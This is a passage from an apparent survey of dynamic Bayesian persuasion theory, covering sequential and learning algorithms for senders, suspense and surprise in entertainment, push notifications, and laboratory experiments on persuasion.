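*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a single receiver who stays forever. If she is short-sighted, a computer can find the sender's best policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If she looks ahead, the sender's advice in one situation affects her choices in every situation that can lead there.

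In their example, the sender wants the receiver to move from a starting point to a middle point and then take an exit. Leaving the starting point is a gamble whose result depends on the state, and the receiver will not take it without information. If the sender tells her the truth, a short-sighted receiver moves to the middle point and takes the exit, which gives the sender 6. A forward-looking receiver keeps going back to the starting point for more information, and the sender gets only 4/3. The sender can do better with the forward-looking receiver by giving less accurate advice. If it recommends the right gamble 10% of the time and otherwise picks one at random, each visit to the starting point is worth only 0.1 to her, so she takes the exit and the sender gets 5.55.

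Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best policy of this kind is hard. Let λ be the number of situations in which the state is uncertain. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction 1/λ of the best payoff, even with only two possible states. The proof shows that a fast algorithm for the sender's problem would also give one for a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network such that no two are connected.

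Gan and colleagues also offer a policy that is easier to compute. The sender finds, in polynomial time, the best advice for a receiver who plans ahead but expects no further information, then threatens to stop all advice if she ever disobeys. They prove that a forward-looking receiver will obey, because following the advice is worth at least as much to her as continuing without any. In the example, the sender tells her the truth at the starting point, recommends the exit, and gets the full 6. In general, this policy can be worse for the sender than the best one.

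Even a single round of messages can be hard to design when there are several receivers. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019) study a sender who writes privately to players before they play a game in stages. Each player decides whether to follow the sender's recommendation before seeing it. The best messages can be found in polynomial time for two players, but finding them is NP-hard for three or more.

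### Keeping track of promises

The hardness result for a forward-looking receiver applies to advice that depends only on the current situation or a fixed number of recent steps. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, show that the best policy may need to depend on more of the history. The sender may have promised the receiver future benefits in return for her earlier actions, so it cannot ignore how she reached the current situation, as the decision maker in an ordinary Markov decision process can.

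Their illustration is a ride-hailing platform that wants drivers at a distant airport. In a two-step version, half of the drivers arrive at the airport with a passenger. The other half are in the city without one and can either drive out empty, at a cost of 0.2, or go home. Each driver at the airport gets a request that is good for her with probability 0.3. Accepting gives her 1 if the request is good and −1 if it is not, and the platform earns 1 from each acceptance.

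Under the prosecutor's signal, the driver accepts with probability 0.6 and her average gain is zero. If the platform recommends fewer bad requests so that her average gain rises to g, she accepts with probability 0.6 − g.

| policy at the airport | gain for a driver who came with a passenger | gain for a driver who came empty | platform's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| same advice, as persuasive as possible | 0 | she goes home | 0.3 |
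| same advice, good enough to attract empty drivers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| advice that depends on how she came | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of driver are in the same place facing the same request, so a policy that depends only on the current situation has to treat them alike, and its payoff is at most 0.4. The third policy gives more reliable recommendations only to the drivers who need that incentive, those who came empty. It recommends all the good requests to everyone, 3/7 of the bad ones to drivers who came with a passenger, and 1/7 of the bad ones to drivers who came empty.

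A policy that depends on the whole past is too large to write down. With ten situations and five actions, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible histories by the tenth step. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with one number, the payoff that the sender has promised the receiver from now on. At each step the policy takes the situation, the state and the current promise, and gives a recommendation and a new promise for each possible next situation. It has to satisfy two conditions:

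- Honesty: the receiver's expected payoff now, plus the promise she will carry into the next step, is at least the current promise.
- Obedience: for each recommendation, her payoff now plus the next promise is at least what she could get by disobeying and then continuing without advice.

Neither condition depends on anything beyond the next step, so the algorithm can work backwards, filling in a table of the sender's best payoff for each situation and each promise. In the example, the entry for the airport and a promise of g is 0.6 − g, for g up to 0.3. Keeping a promise of 0.3 requires full disclosure, and larger promises are impossible to keep. At the first step, the platform reads off the entry for a promise of 0 or 0.2, depending on whether the driver has a passenger.

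Promises can take any value, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. Because of the rounding, the receiver may be able to gain a small amount ε by disobeying. If she ignores gains of that size, the sender gets at least as much as under the best exactly obedient policy. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. For ε = 0.01, ten steps and payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step, the grid has about 20,000 promises, so the table for ten situations has about two million entries.

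Allowing more complicated policies thus makes the best one easier to find. If advice depends only on the situation, the same advice must serve every path that leads there. Letting it also depend on the promise allows those paths to be handled separately. Fan and Shen (2024), in *A Fast Algorithm for k-Memory Messaging Scheme Design in Dynamic Environments*, compromise by letting the sender remember the last k steps. They prove that the receiver then needs to remember only k steps too. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but in their tests it came close to a commercial solver's payoff in much less time.

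### Learning the prior without losing trust

These algorithms take the prior and all the payoffs as inputs. A platform may have to learn some of them from experience, and the prosecutor's example shows how a small error can make a signal fail. Suppose he thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty when the true figure, which the judge knows, is 29%. The signal he thinks is best raises her belief in guilt to only 0.488 instead of 0.5, so she acquits everybody.

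Jibang Wu and colleagues study a sender who repeats a Markov persuasion process T times. The sender knows the receivers' payoffs, as a platform that sets its drivers' pay might, but does not know the prior, its own payoffs or how the situation changes. Their algorithm keeps a range of priors that fit the data so far and uses only signals that the receiver would obey under all of them. A signal that reveals the truth always qualifies, because the receiver will follow it. If the prosecutor knew only that the prior probability of guilt was between 0.29 and 0.31, he would send "guilty" for 41% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. At a true prior of 0.3, he would win 58.6% of cases, compared with the best possible 60%.

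The algorithm is optimistic about everything else. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely seen in a given situation and state, so it recommends them often enough to learn their effects.

After t repetitions, the range of priors and the loss from caution both shrink in proportion to 1/√t. Over T repetitions, the losses from caution add up to order √T, as do the losses from exploring, so regret against a sender who knew everything from the start grows like √T. The bound also grows with the square of H. It requires that every action be clearly the best one for the receiver in some states that are not too rare. If an action were best only at one exact belief, a sender with an imperfect estimate would never hit that belief, and its regret could grow in proportion to T.

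### A receiver who hides what she believes

The receiver's prior may differ from the true frequencies of the states, and then data about the states won't reveal it. The sender has to infer the prior from the receiver's choices, but a receiver who stays for many periods may choose misleadingly to get better information later. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies this problem for a patient sender and a receiver who discounts the future. Its main example is a company that charges for the use of a language model and can judge better than the customer whether a request will succeed.

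The algorithm uses binary search to estimate the judge's prior. If the prosecutor sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and a chosen share of the innocent, the judge convicts only if her prior is above a level he can calculate. He learns from her verdict whether her prior is above that level, then changes the share and repeats, halving the range of possible priors each time.

To discourage the receiver from lying, the algorithm records one action and then repeats the same signal for m more periods, ignoring what she does. If her discount factor is γ and her payoff per period is between 0 and 1, misleading the sender can gain her at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and m = 100, that is about 0.0002. She will therefore lie only when she is almost indifferent, and the resulting error is small. Locating her prior to within about 1/T takes about log T halvings with a delay of about log T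 periods each, so regret grows like (log T)². For a million periods this is about 190, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for √T. Discounting is essential, because Li and Lin prove that against a perfectly patient receiver, no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to T.

Regret is measured against two benchmarks. The static benchmark is the best payoff from a single period multiplied by T, the number of periods. The dynamic benchmark is the highest total payoff for a sender who knows the receiver's prior and can make later information depend on earlier behaviour. The dynamic benchmark is never lower than the static one and can be higher.

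Each day, brand A is right for the customer with probability 0.45, brand B with probability 0.45, and neither with probability 0.1. The right brand is worth 1 to her, the wrong one 0, and the app's own brand always 0.4. The app earns 1 when she buys its own brand. On a single day, its best signal sells its brand half the time. The signal pools the days when neither brand is right with some of the others, so that she gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and buys the app's brand. On the remaining days it tells her the truth. She gets 0.7 on average, compared with 0.45 from guessing between A and B.

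Over two days, the static benchmark is an average of one sale of the app's own brand. But the app can reveal no information on the first day, ask the customer to buy its own brand, and threaten to withhold the second day's advice if she refuses. Agreeing lowers her payoff by 0.05 on the first day and protects a gain of 0.25 on the second, so she agrees if her discount factor is at least 0.2. The app then sells its own brand 1.5 times on average.

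The threat works because the customer benefits from the best single-day signal and could lose that benefit. The prosecutor has no such threat because his signal gives the judge no benefit. With only two actions and a correct prior, the benchmarks are equal because promises of information cannot improve on the best single message, as in Zhao and colleagues' model.

Li and Lin also reach (log T)² regret against the dynamic benchmark, but allowing for uncertainty about the prior is harder there. Changing a signal to make each recommendation safer to follow can lower the receiver's average payoff from the advice, which weakens the threat of withdrawing it. Their adjustment makes the recommendations safer without lowering that average.

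### A receiver with sources of her own

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who knows the prior and the payoffs but cannot see another source the receiver consults, such as a review site. The receiver has two actions, and the source's accuracy never changes.

Suppose the judge reads a newspaper that is right about each defendant 80% of the time. The newspaper decides her verdict only if the prosecutor's evidence leaves her belief that the defendant is guilty between 0.2 and 0.8, as with the required test that came after his investigation. If he knew the newspaper's accuracy, he would choose evidence that moves her belief from the prior of 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.8 and win 43% of cases, but he does not know it.

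He can find out by trying signals that lead to different beliefs and comparing her verdicts with the truth. As the belief rises past 0.2, her chance of convicting a guilty defendant jumps from 0 to 0.8, and her chance of convicting an innocent one jumps from 0 to 0.2. He learns from the location of the jumps when the newspaper starts to change her mind, and from their sizes how often it reports guilt in each state. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for such jumps along a single line of beliefs, so it doesn't have to explore every combination when there are many states. It then uses one cautious signal in the remaining rounds.

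The algorithm's regret grows like T^(3/4), which for a million rounds is about 32,000, or 3% of the rounds, ignoring constants. The number of exploratory rounds grows polynomially with the number of states and private messages, but computing the final signal can take exponential time. Vurankaya and Topcu also describe work on senders who do not know the receiver's payoffs. Castiglioni and colleagues (2020) assumed that the receiver in each round could be any type from a known list, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) allowed both the prior and the payoffs to be unknown. In both papers, the sender is the receiver's only source of information.

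## What experiments and field data show

Most of this literature is theoretical, and few researchers have tested whether people behave as the models predict, partly because the necessary data are hard to get. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, notes that outside the laboratory an observer can't see what receivers already know or which signals the sender could have used, and can't easily find out what people want. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying entertainment, because they can roughly estimate what the audience believes from the score of a match.

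### When people enjoy the news itself

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, study receivers who have no decision to make and simply enjoy the movement of their beliefs. The sender might be a novelist or a sports league. If μₜ is a reader's probability in chapter t that the butler is guilty, then in the simplest version

suspense in chapter t = √E[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²],

surprise in chapter t = |μₜ − μₜ₋₁|.

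Suspense, which a reader feels before news arrives, is the standard deviation of her next belief. Surprise is how far her belief has just moved.

However the sender reveals the truth, the variances of the reader's belief changes add up on average to μ₀(1 − μ₀), where μ₀ is the prior. Suspense depends on the square root of the variance in each chapter, so four small variances produce more suspense than one variance four times as large. The sender therefore maximizes suspense by keeping the variance the same in every chapter.

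Suppose the butler is guilty with probability 1/2 and the novel has three chapters. The budget is 1/4, so each chapter gets 1/12 and produces suspense of 0.29. The reader's belief is 0.79 or 0.21 after the first chapter, 0.91 or 0.09 after the second, and 1 or 0 at the end. A reader at 0.79 will probably become more suspicious in the second chapter, but she has a 15% chance of meeting a plot twist that lowers her belief to 0.09. A reader at 0.91 has a 9% chance of learning in the last chapter that the butler is innocent. Plot twists therefore become rarer and larger, and the reader never learns the truth before the end.

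To maximise surprise in a three-chapter novel, the sender first moves the reader's belief to 1/4 or 3/4. In the second chapter, he reveals the ending with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the belief to 1/2, leaving the ending for the last chapter.

| policy | total suspense | total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| reveal everything in one chapter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| best for suspense | 0.87 | 0.66 |
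| best for surprise | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For this audience, revealing the truth all at once is the worst way to do it. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, by contrast, the receiver values information only for her decision, and suspense keeps her waiting.

A sender who wants to create surprise also needs commitment. If a reader's belief goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 1, her total surprise is 0.5. If it returns to 1/2 on the way, the total is 1. A novelist who could choose the plot as he went along would always return the belief to 1/2, but readers who expected this would stop believing the early clues. Ely and colleagues find that without commitment, he could do no better than reveal everything at once. A sender who maximises suspense has no reason to do this, because every path yields the same suspense, 0.87.

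"Suspense and Surprise" applies its theory to sport. Football, with its long quiet spells and rare goals, resembles the best policy for suspense, and basketball, with its many small swings, resembles the best one for surprise. A sport designed for suspense would award the match to the last team to score and make scoring harder as time passed. A playoff series should be one game long if the better team wins 80% of games, five if it wins 70%, and 23 if it wins 60%.

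Christenfeld and Leavitt reported in 2011 that readers prefer stories with spoilers, which seems to contradict the theory. Ely and colleagues reply that this held only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Tennis, football and game streams

To test the theory, researchers estimate each side's chance of winning at every moment of a match, calculate suspense and surprise from these estimates, and compare them with audience size. Bizzozero, Flepp and Franck (2016), in *The importance of suspense and surprise in entertainment demand*, did this for 80 men's singles matches at Wimbledon between 2009 and 2014, using 8,563 minute-by-minute audience figures. Within a match, higher suspense and higher surprise each predicted a larger audience.

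*Unscripted Drama* (Tena Horrillo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) found the same result in close to 50,000 minutes of English Premier League broadcasts. It also found that audiences respond to shock, which it defines as the gap between the current chances of each result and the chances before kick-off. When a weak team has led for an hour, the next minute brings little surprise but a great deal of shock.

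Audience totals are hard to interpret, however. Each minute's audience includes people who stayed because of earlier suspense, and an exciting broadcast may attract newcomers through word of mouth. Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022), in *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, separate these effects by tracking when viewers arrive and leave. They study 104 professional games of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, on the streaming site Twitch in 2019. A game lasts up to 30 rounds, and the first team to win 16 rounds wins. They estimate the chance of winning from each score using the results of 95,348 other games.

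Their audience totals look like those of the earlier studies. When both measures are in the regression, a rise of one standard deviation in suspense goes with 1.2% more viewers, and the same rise in surprise with 0.7% more. The decisions behind the totals give a different picture:

| | effect of suspense | effect of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| viewers deciding whether to stay | 0.27 percentage points more likely to stay for the next round | none detected |
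| people deciding whether to join | none detected | none detected |

People who have not yet joined don't know the score, so suspense should not affect whether they join, and it doesn't. This is good evidence that the effect on current viewers comes from the game itself and not from advertising or the time of day. The effect per round is small because about 95% of viewers stay anyway, but it accumulates. For games that lasted 30 rounds, the model predicts that the audience grows by 101% with the most suspenseful path of scores and 79% with the least. That difference is about 9% of the range of audience growth that Simonov and colleagues observed.

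The Twitch result does not prove that viewers dislike surprise or are indifferent to it. Someone deciding whether to stay has already enjoyed the last surprise, so only the prospect of another gives her a reason to keep watching. In *Entertainment Demand from Expectations*, a study of basketball broadcasts, Kaplan and Zorrilla (2022) show that under slightly different definitions suspense equals expected surprise. Baseball data show the same pattern as the Twitch data, though. According to Simonov and colleagues, Liu and co-authors tracked the eyes and faces of television viewers in a panel of 800 households and found that attention rose with suspense but not with surprise.

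Other studies have tested whether the formal definition of suspense matches what people feel. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that it explained players' feelings in an experiment with a game based on blackjack. Pawlowski, Rambaccussing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring entertainment utility from football games*, analysed 19 million tweets about 380 Premier League matches and found that reactions depend on which team a fan supports. The basic model leaves this out because its audience cares about how beliefs move, not who wins.

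These studies show how viewers respond to the swings a game happens to produce, but no sport follows the best policy in *Suspense and Surprise*, so they don't show that viewers would prefer it to every other. Simonov and colleagues come closest to evaluating a design. Using simulations from their fitted model, they estimate that past changes to the rules of Counter-Strike raised tournament viewing by 4.1%, and that showing people the score before they join would add 1.3%. Ely and colleagues suggested testing preferences directly by offering audiences different release policies and seeing which attracts more people.

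### Push notifications

Phone notifications would suit a field test, since a company can change them at will, but the main work on them is theoretical. In Iyer and Zhong's *Pushing Notifications as Dynamic Information Design* (2020), a firm wants a consumer to check its app as often as possible, whereas the sender in Ely's *Beeps* wants a worker to ignore her inbox. The consumer doesn't know whether anything new has arrived or what it is worth to her, and the uncertainty makes her anxious until she checks.

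Iyer and Zhong show that notifications can increase checking even though they remove some of the uncertainty. Without notifications, a user's anxiety may build up too slowly to make her check. With them, she is calm while the phone is silent, and a notification raises her anxiety enough to make her look at once. The firm splits her beliefs the way the prosecutor splits the judge's.

Iyer and Zhong prove that, under certain conditions, the firm can increase checking further by sending phantom notifications when nothing has arrived or by staying silent about some real arrivals, even though the consumer knows it does this. Their result is theoretical, so data are needed to establish whether real users respond this way.

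### Persuasion in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prior, the payoffs and the available signals, and so can calculate the best policy exactly and measure how far people depart from it. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, ran an experiment with 197 students at the University of Arizona. In the part with one sender, a computer draws a ball from a box with 3 red and 7 blue balls. The sender earns money if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns money if she guesses correctly. The sender chooses between a device that reveals the colour, one that reveals nothing, and a noisy one that reports "red" for every red ball and for 20% of blue ones.

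The sender wins when the receiver guesses red. After the noisy device reports "red", the ball is red with probability 68%, so the receiver should guess red. If receivers do this, a sender using the noisy device wins 44% of the time, compared with 30% if he reveals the colour. Senders chose the noisy device 66% of the time over 30 rounds, and 70% in the last ten. Most of their other choices revealed the colour. Receivers guessed red after 86% of the noisy device's "red" reports.

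Wu and Ye report similar results from other experiments. In Nguyen's experiment, the share of senders using the predicted option rose above 60%, and the share of receivers choosing their best action rose above 90%. Au and Li found that receivers responded less to evidence than the theory predicts. They suggest that receivers punish senders who tell them too little, even when doing so lowers the receivers' own payoff.

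In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) vary how far the sender can commit and whether his messages must be true. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who may lie gets nobody convicted without commitment and 60% of defendants convicted with it. If he may stay silent but not lie, then without commitment he gets only the 30% who are guilty convicted, because the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence. With full commitment he again gets 60% convicted, by promising to stay silent about all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent and to reveal that the rest are innocent.

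Partial commitment lies between these cases. Suppose the prosecutor may lie, and his announced plan binds him only some of the time. Otherwise, he always says "guilty". The judge will believe him only if he says this of at most 3/7 of innocent defendants, so the plan must bind him at least 57% of the time. Above that level, he can offset the lies he tells when unbound with a more honest plan and still get 60% of defendants convicted. More commitment should therefore lead to more information when messages may be false, but to less when they must be true.

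Fréchette and colleagues found that behaviour moved in both predicted directions as commitment changed, which strongly supports the theory because the two predictions are opposite. However, the size of the changes did not match the predictions. Some senders did not make full use of their ability to commit, which the paper calls commitment blindness. They revealed too much when messages had to be true and too little when messages could be false. As a result, whether messages had to be true made a difference even where the theory predicts it should not.

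According to Wu and Ye's summary of these results, receivers also departed from the theory, changing their choices gradually with the strength of the evidence instead of switching at a threshold. In theory, the prosecutor's best signal brings the judge exactly to her threshold, a belief of 0.5. If she convicted only half the time at that belief, the prosecutor would win 30% of cases. If the signal instead raised her belief to 0.68, and she convicted 86% of the time as Wu and Ye's receivers did, the prosecutor would win 38%. A sender facing real people may therefore do better by revealing more than the theory recommends.

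### Senders who take turns

The other part of Wu and Ye's experiment tests sequential persuasion in the laboratory. It adds a second sender, who sees the first sender's device and report, then chooses his own device, and earns money if the receiver guesses blue. His noisy device errs towards blue. As with the prosecutor and the attorney, the theory predicts that the first sender will reveal everything.

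When a second sender was added, the first sender still chose the noisy device most often, although its share fell by 18 percentage points. The share of the fully revealing device rose by 10 points, which could be due to chance. The two senders' signals together were still more informative than one sender's. A receiver who used them perfectly would have guessed right 95.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% with one sender. Actual receivers guessed right 93% and 86% of the time, respectively. About three-quarters of the gain in informativeness came from what the second sender added, and the rest from greater openness by the first.

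The first sender had little reason to switch from the noisy device to revealing the colour. Revealing it wins 30% of the time, while the noisy device wins 24% if the second sender makes the best reply, which is to use his own noisy device. But after a noisy report of "red", only 56% of second senders made that reply. Another 31% revealed the colour, and the 14% who added nothing let the first sender win 44% of the time. Averaged over these replies, the noisy device would win about 29% of the time even if receivers never made a mistake. In the experiment, the two devices earned the first sender the same.

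The predictions about sequential persuasion assume that each player expects later players to respond well. In Wu and Ye's experiment, even with only two senders and 30 rounds of practice, later players made enough mistakes to remove the incentive for full disclosure. Wu and Ye tested only opposed senders, in one order and with three devices each, so their results do not test Li and Norman's findings that the order of speakers can change what the receiver learns and that an extra sender can leave her knowing less.

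### Persuasion over time

Few laboratory experiments study persuasion that unfolds over time. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* varies when subjects receive free information and measures how much they pay for their own information beforehand. It finds that timing matters, but no sender chooses the timing to influence them. *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games* is closer to dynamic persuasion, but it was registered for March and April 2026 and is listed as in development. Its sender receives verifiable evidence over time and decides when to disclose it, and the theory predicts that early disclosure will hurt the sender. This sender has private information, whereas in most of the models above the sender designs evidence that neither side has yet seen.

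As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have tested these predictions:

- A sender who wants a receiver's time should disclose at one date if his payoff from her time is concave, and at random dates if it is convex.
- Promised information can make people work longer than any single message would, as when a sender moves the goalposts.
- A sender can release information in stages to make up for not being able to commit to future signals.
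- When evidence is costly for both sides, persuasion may collapse or come close to the best single-message outcome. Che and colleagues find equilibria of both kinds, so only data could show which one people settle on.

The gradual responses of laboratory receivers are a reason to doubt that the best policies would work as predicted, because many of these policies keep the receiver indifferent for a long time. Suppose a receiver will wait at most ten periods on average, and leaves 20% of the time whenever she is exactly indifferent. If the sender promises the truth in period 10, she is indifferent only at the start, because after one period the truth is closer and waiting is strictly better. Her average wait is 8 periods. If he instead offers a 10% chance of the truth in each period, she is indifferent every time, and her average wait is only 2.9 periods. In theory, the two policies are equally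 good for a sender who values every period the same, but with this receiver, promising the truth in period 10 would be far better.
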